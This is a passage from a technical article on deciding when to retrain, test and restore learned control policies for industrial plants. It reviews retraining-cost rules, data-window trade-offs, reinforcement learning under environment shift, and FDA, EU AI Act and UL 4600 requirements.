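Using the 95th percentile guards against forecasts that happen to be too favourable. Regol and colleagues tested the method on seven classification datasets, two of them synthetic. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, it had the lowest total cost on six and came a close second on the seventh, which concerned flight delays. On some datasets the advantage was tiny. On data about electricity prices it was larger:

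| Rule | Retrainings, $\alpha = 0.9$ | Total cost, $\alpha = 0.9$ | Retrainings, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Total cost, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm (ADWIN, 5% level) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Periodic, with the interval chosen from past data | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Forecast of costs | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The alarm rule doesn't use the cost of retraining, so it retrained equally often at both costs. The forecasting rule nearly matched perfect foresight when retraining was expensive, but it retrained less than half as often as would have been best when retraining was cheap.

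Regol and colleagues also prove a limit that can rule out retraining without any forecasting. If models trained in neighbouring periods never differ by more than $L$ in error rate on the same data, the best schedule has at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings. With ten periods, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $L = 0.01$, the limit is 0.5, so the best schedule has no retrainings. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it might have up to six.

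These rules minimise average cost, so they are a poor guide to rare disasters. A fault that has never occurred does not appear in past error rates, so the forecast gives it no weight. The method also needs error measurements from every period. It can help an operator decide when to replace a policy that is already out of service, but the operator should use an alarm or an expiry date to decide when to take a policy out of service.

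### How many old records to keep

Old records reduce random noise but describe a plant that has since changed. To see how these effects balance, suppose an operator estimates one quantity, such as the pressure rise at a given pump speed, by averaging the latest $w$ records. Each record has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true value moves steadily by $v$ per record. The average age of the records is about $w/2$, so the estimate lags behind the present value by $vw/2$. The noise in the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$. Adding the two gives a simple measure of error:

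$$E(w) = \frac{vw}{2} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{w}}.$$

At the minimum, the slope is zero:

$$\frac{v}{2} - \frac{\sigma}{2w^{3/2}} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \left(\frac{\sigma}{v}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $v = 0.001$, the best window is $1000^{2/3} = 100$ records, and the error is 0.15. If the drift were eight times as fast, the best window would shrink to 25 records and the error would double.

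For safety, a short window has a cost that this formula leaves out. The last column below gives the chance that the window contains no example of an event that occurs once in a thousand records, such as a sudden loss of water flow:

| Records in the window | Error from drift | Error from noise | Total | Chance of no rare event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 90% |
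| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.01 | 5.01 | Below 0.01% |

The window with the smallest error probably contains no rare events. At one record every five minutes, it covers just over eight hours, so it may also lack a night or a weekend. Shorter windows cover fewer conditions, and a pessimistic learner trained without weekend data will treat ordinary Sunday conditions as unknown.

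Operators can use different time windows for different data, estimating a fast-changing quantity, such as the condenser's effectiveness, from recent records and keeping records of rare events for years. There is also a case for keeping evidence of danger longer than evidence of safety. Avoiding a pump setting because it caused a trip three years ago uses a little extra electricity, while relying on a setting because it was harmless three years ago could destroy a compressor.

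### When old conditions return

The window formula assumes steady drift in one direction. After a sudden jump of size $M$, the operator has $n_{\text{old}}$ records from before it and $n_{\text{new}}$ from after it. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) give the weight on the old average that minimises the expected squared error:

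$$\beta = \frac{\sigma^2/n_{\text{new}}}{M^2 + \sigma^2/n_{\text{old}} + \sigma^2/n_{\text{new}}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, 10,000 old records and 100 new ones, the old records should get 99% of the weight if nothing changed, 50% after a jump of 0.1, and 1% after a jump of 1.

They tested this trade-off in September 2026 on simulated robots that keep learning as they act. A walking robot reused either its whole history or only its latest 10,000 records, which covered about 20 training episodes. A third method, based on earlier work called WMAR, kept a deliberately varied selection of past experience. The table gives the average reward per episode after the change:

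| Change | Whole history | Latest 10,000 records | Varied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actuators permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One actuator permanently dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Half strength and full strength in turn | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| None | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old records raised the reward after a large permanent change, but lowered it when the old conditions came back and cut it by a fifth when nothing had changed. A random sample of 10,000 records from the whole history did worse than either the whole history or the latest records, so the benefit after a permanent change did not come from having fewer records. After a permanent loss of strength, discarding all earlier records once, at the moment of the change, earned a reward of 425, compared with 288 for a moving window of the latest records in the same set of runs. Under recurring change, however,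 discarding everything once earned 312, compared with 487 for keeping the whole history.

Whether forgetting helped also depended on the size of the change. It hurt when the actuators kept 60% of their strength and helped when they kept 50%. With a different learning algorithm, forgetting did not clearly help after an actuator failed, but it still hurt when conditions alternated. An operator who doesn't know whether a change is permanent therefore has good reason to archive old records instead of deleting them.

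Detecting a change was not enough to determine which records to use. Yang and colleagues built a selector that estimates two things from the robot's movements: the size of the change, and how reliably a record's age indicates whether it is out of date. The selector detected the permanent halving of strength one episode after it happened in all five runs, but chose the better way of handling old data in only three. It chose correctly in 19 of 24 runs with permanent and recurring changes. However, it used data from each complete run, whereas an operator has to decide without knowing what comes next.

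### Using old data with a safeguard

Theoretical work offers a way to use old data without depending on them. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) studies a learner that has a log from an old environment and can experiment in a new one. The algorithm estimates the new transition probabilities twice, once from the new data alone and once from all the data. Each estimate comes with a region that should contain the true values, and the algorithm considers only values in both regions. The overlap is small and learning is fast if the old data are informative, and the region from the new data still protects the learner if they are not.

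Performance here is measured by regret, the total reward lost compared with always running the best policy. For a learner that ignores the old data, the upper limit on regret grows with $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. The method's limit is never worse than this, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. If the old data has good coverage, contains on the order of $K^2$ runs and comes from an environment that differs from the new one by less than about $1/K$, regret grows only with $\log K$. For 10,000 episodes, $\sqrt{K}$ is 100 and $\log K$ is about 9. When coverage is weaker, the method tolerates a proportionally smaller difference between the environments.

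The result requires a known upper limit on the shift. If an operator sets the limit too low, the combined region can exclude the plant's true values, and the safeguard then fails. The algorithm is also optimistic, meaning that it chooses the action that looks best under the most favourable values still possible. It learns from these trials, but in a plant they could include the setting that trips the compressor, and regret counts a trip only as lost reward.

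The theory also explains why data produced by a learned policy can be narrow. A policy that adapts while it collects data increasingly chooses the actions it already ranks highest, so the least-tried actions make up a smaller share of the log as it grows. Zhang and Sinclair show that such data can still help in some cases, but they also give a counterexample in which data covering the old environment's best policy are not enough because the new environment has a different best policy. For example, a log of excellent decisions for a clean condenser may contain almost no information about how to run a fouled one.

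### Why a retrained policy needs a new safety argument

Retraining produces a new policy from a new dataset, so none of the four premises is guaranteed to still hold. The first premise, that the data contain only safe states, is likely to be false because the records of the lapse may include the breaches that revealed it. Deleting those records makes the premise true again but removes the evidence of what went wrong. The second premise has to hold for the new policy and the new dataset's support, which may be much smaller without the old records.

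Mixing old and new records undermines the third premise, because no single set of transition probabilities produced them. Suppose the log has 10,000 old records of a pump setting with no trips and 100 new records of the same setting with ten trips. Pooling them gives an estimated 0.1% chance of a trip, but the present chance is about 10%. The pessimism penalty is only 0.03, because it doesn't account for the records' age, so a learner that seems well protected would choose the setting. The fourth premise, about the meaning of the sensor readings, fails if a technician recalibrated a sensor between the old and new records.

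The new policy can also cause more drift, and tests of the old policy provide little evidence about how tenants or equipment will respond to the new one. Even if repeated retraining converges, the final policy can be harmful.

### Testing the new policy

Operators usually have plenty of old data and little from after the change. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) show how to estimate a policy's present performance from both. They fit a model of rewards to the old data and use the new data to correct its errors:

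$$\hat J = \text{average predicted reward} + \text{average weighted error on new records}.$$

The weights correct for differences between the new policy's choices and those of the controller that collected the records. If the old model predicts an average reward of 0.70 and the new records average 0.08 lower than predicted after weighting, the estimate is 0.62. Out-of-date predictions make this estimate noisier but do not bias it. To reduce the noise, Liu and colleagues first rescale the predictions to fit the new records. For example, if every reward has halved since the old data were logged, the rescaling halves the predictions and leaves only small errors to correct. Rescaling adds some bias, which vanishes as the number of new records grows.

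A sliding window has no such correction. In their experiments on recommendation systems, the bias from even a short window could invalidate its confidence intervals. Their own method assumes that the dates of the changes are known and that rewards stay fixed between them. It also needs new records of every action the policy might take, which fixed rules do not supply. It estimates average reward, so a rare trip hardly affects the result.

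Showing that an unsafe event is rare takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that the risk over 100 steps is at most 1%, an operator needs 299 independent 100-step runs without an unsafe event, because $0.99^{299}$ is just below 5%. At five minutes per step, that is 104 days of operation. In the earlier examples of steady drift, the guarantee lasted four days, or 40 if the drift was a tenth as fast. The plant would change too much during such a test for the result to apply at the end.

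Ten nearly identical plants could supply the same evidence in about ten days. Operators with a single plant can measure the margin below a limit instead of counting breaches. If the peak pressure on 30 warm afternoons averages 9.6 bar with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, the 11-bar limit is seven standard deviations away. That is strong evidence after one month if extreme afternoons follow the same pattern as ordinary ones.

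### Restoring the learned policy

A new policy can first run in shadow mode, in which it computes settings while the fallback controls the plant. Engineers can then check whether it chooses anything strange, but they cannot see what effects its choices would have. To see those effects, they need to give the policy limited control, as the operator of the Chinese data centre did by handing over its cooling units in stages.

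The operator should set the conditions for each step before the tests begin, since a team that has spent months on a policy may be tempted to relax them. These conditions should also be stricter than those for taking the policy out of service. If a margin of 0.8 bar triggers the fallback and 0.81 bar restores the policy, the plant may switch back and forth repeatedly. Requiring a margin of 1.2 bar for two weeks would prevent this.

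Restoring coverage also requires a new expiry date and new reference data for the monitors. The operator should count the expiry date from the end of the new log, so a 40-day guarantee has only 26 days left after 14 days of testing. Monitors that still compare the plant with its old records will keep raising alarms about a change the new policy already accounts for.

### What the rules require

US regulators allow medical device manufacturers to agree on the retraining procedure in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan that covers the intended modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the agreed method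 and meets acceptance criteria set beforehand.

If retraining fails those criteria, the change falls outside the plan. Making a significant change anyway would probably require a new submission, and departing from the plan can make it illegal to sell the device. The FDA's later final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August, keeps the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that this version still sets out when a change needs a new submission.

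The guidance is not binding, and it leaves the most important numbers to the manufacturer. According to StarFish Medical, an engineering firm, the plan should describe what triggers retraining and which parts of the model may change. The manufacturer proposes both, along with the acceptance thresholds. Such a plan suits drift that somebody foresaw. A hospital waiting for an update still has to decide whether to keep using the old version.

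The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on monitoring. Article 72 (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu in *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*) requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Providers must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and must base the monitoring on a written plan. *Article 15*, published by the European Commission, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It lists backup or fail-safe plans only as one way providers "may" achieve robustness.

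Most of these duties have little practical force in December 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the article on monitoring is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed. But that chapter contains the requirements that providers must monitor compliance with, including those on feedback. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027.

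Some controllers will remain outside these rules. Under the 2026 regulation, a system intended solely for performance optimisation does not fulfil a safety function, so a controller sold only to save energy may not count as high-risk. For systems that do count, the provider still chooses what to measure, how often, and which result should take the system out of service. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a robustness guideline with sections on backup plans and the degradation of systems that keep learning.

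UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, links monitoring to the safety argument. Under the standard, developers write a safety case, which is a structured set of claims with evidence for each, and define safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means that a claim in the safety case may be false. In a chiller plant, next-state prediction error could be used to check the claim that transition probabilities have not changed, and disagreement between two probes could be used to check the claim that sensor readings still mean the same thing. The standard sets no pass mark, so the developer has to decide how much disagreement is too much and what the plant should do when it occurs.
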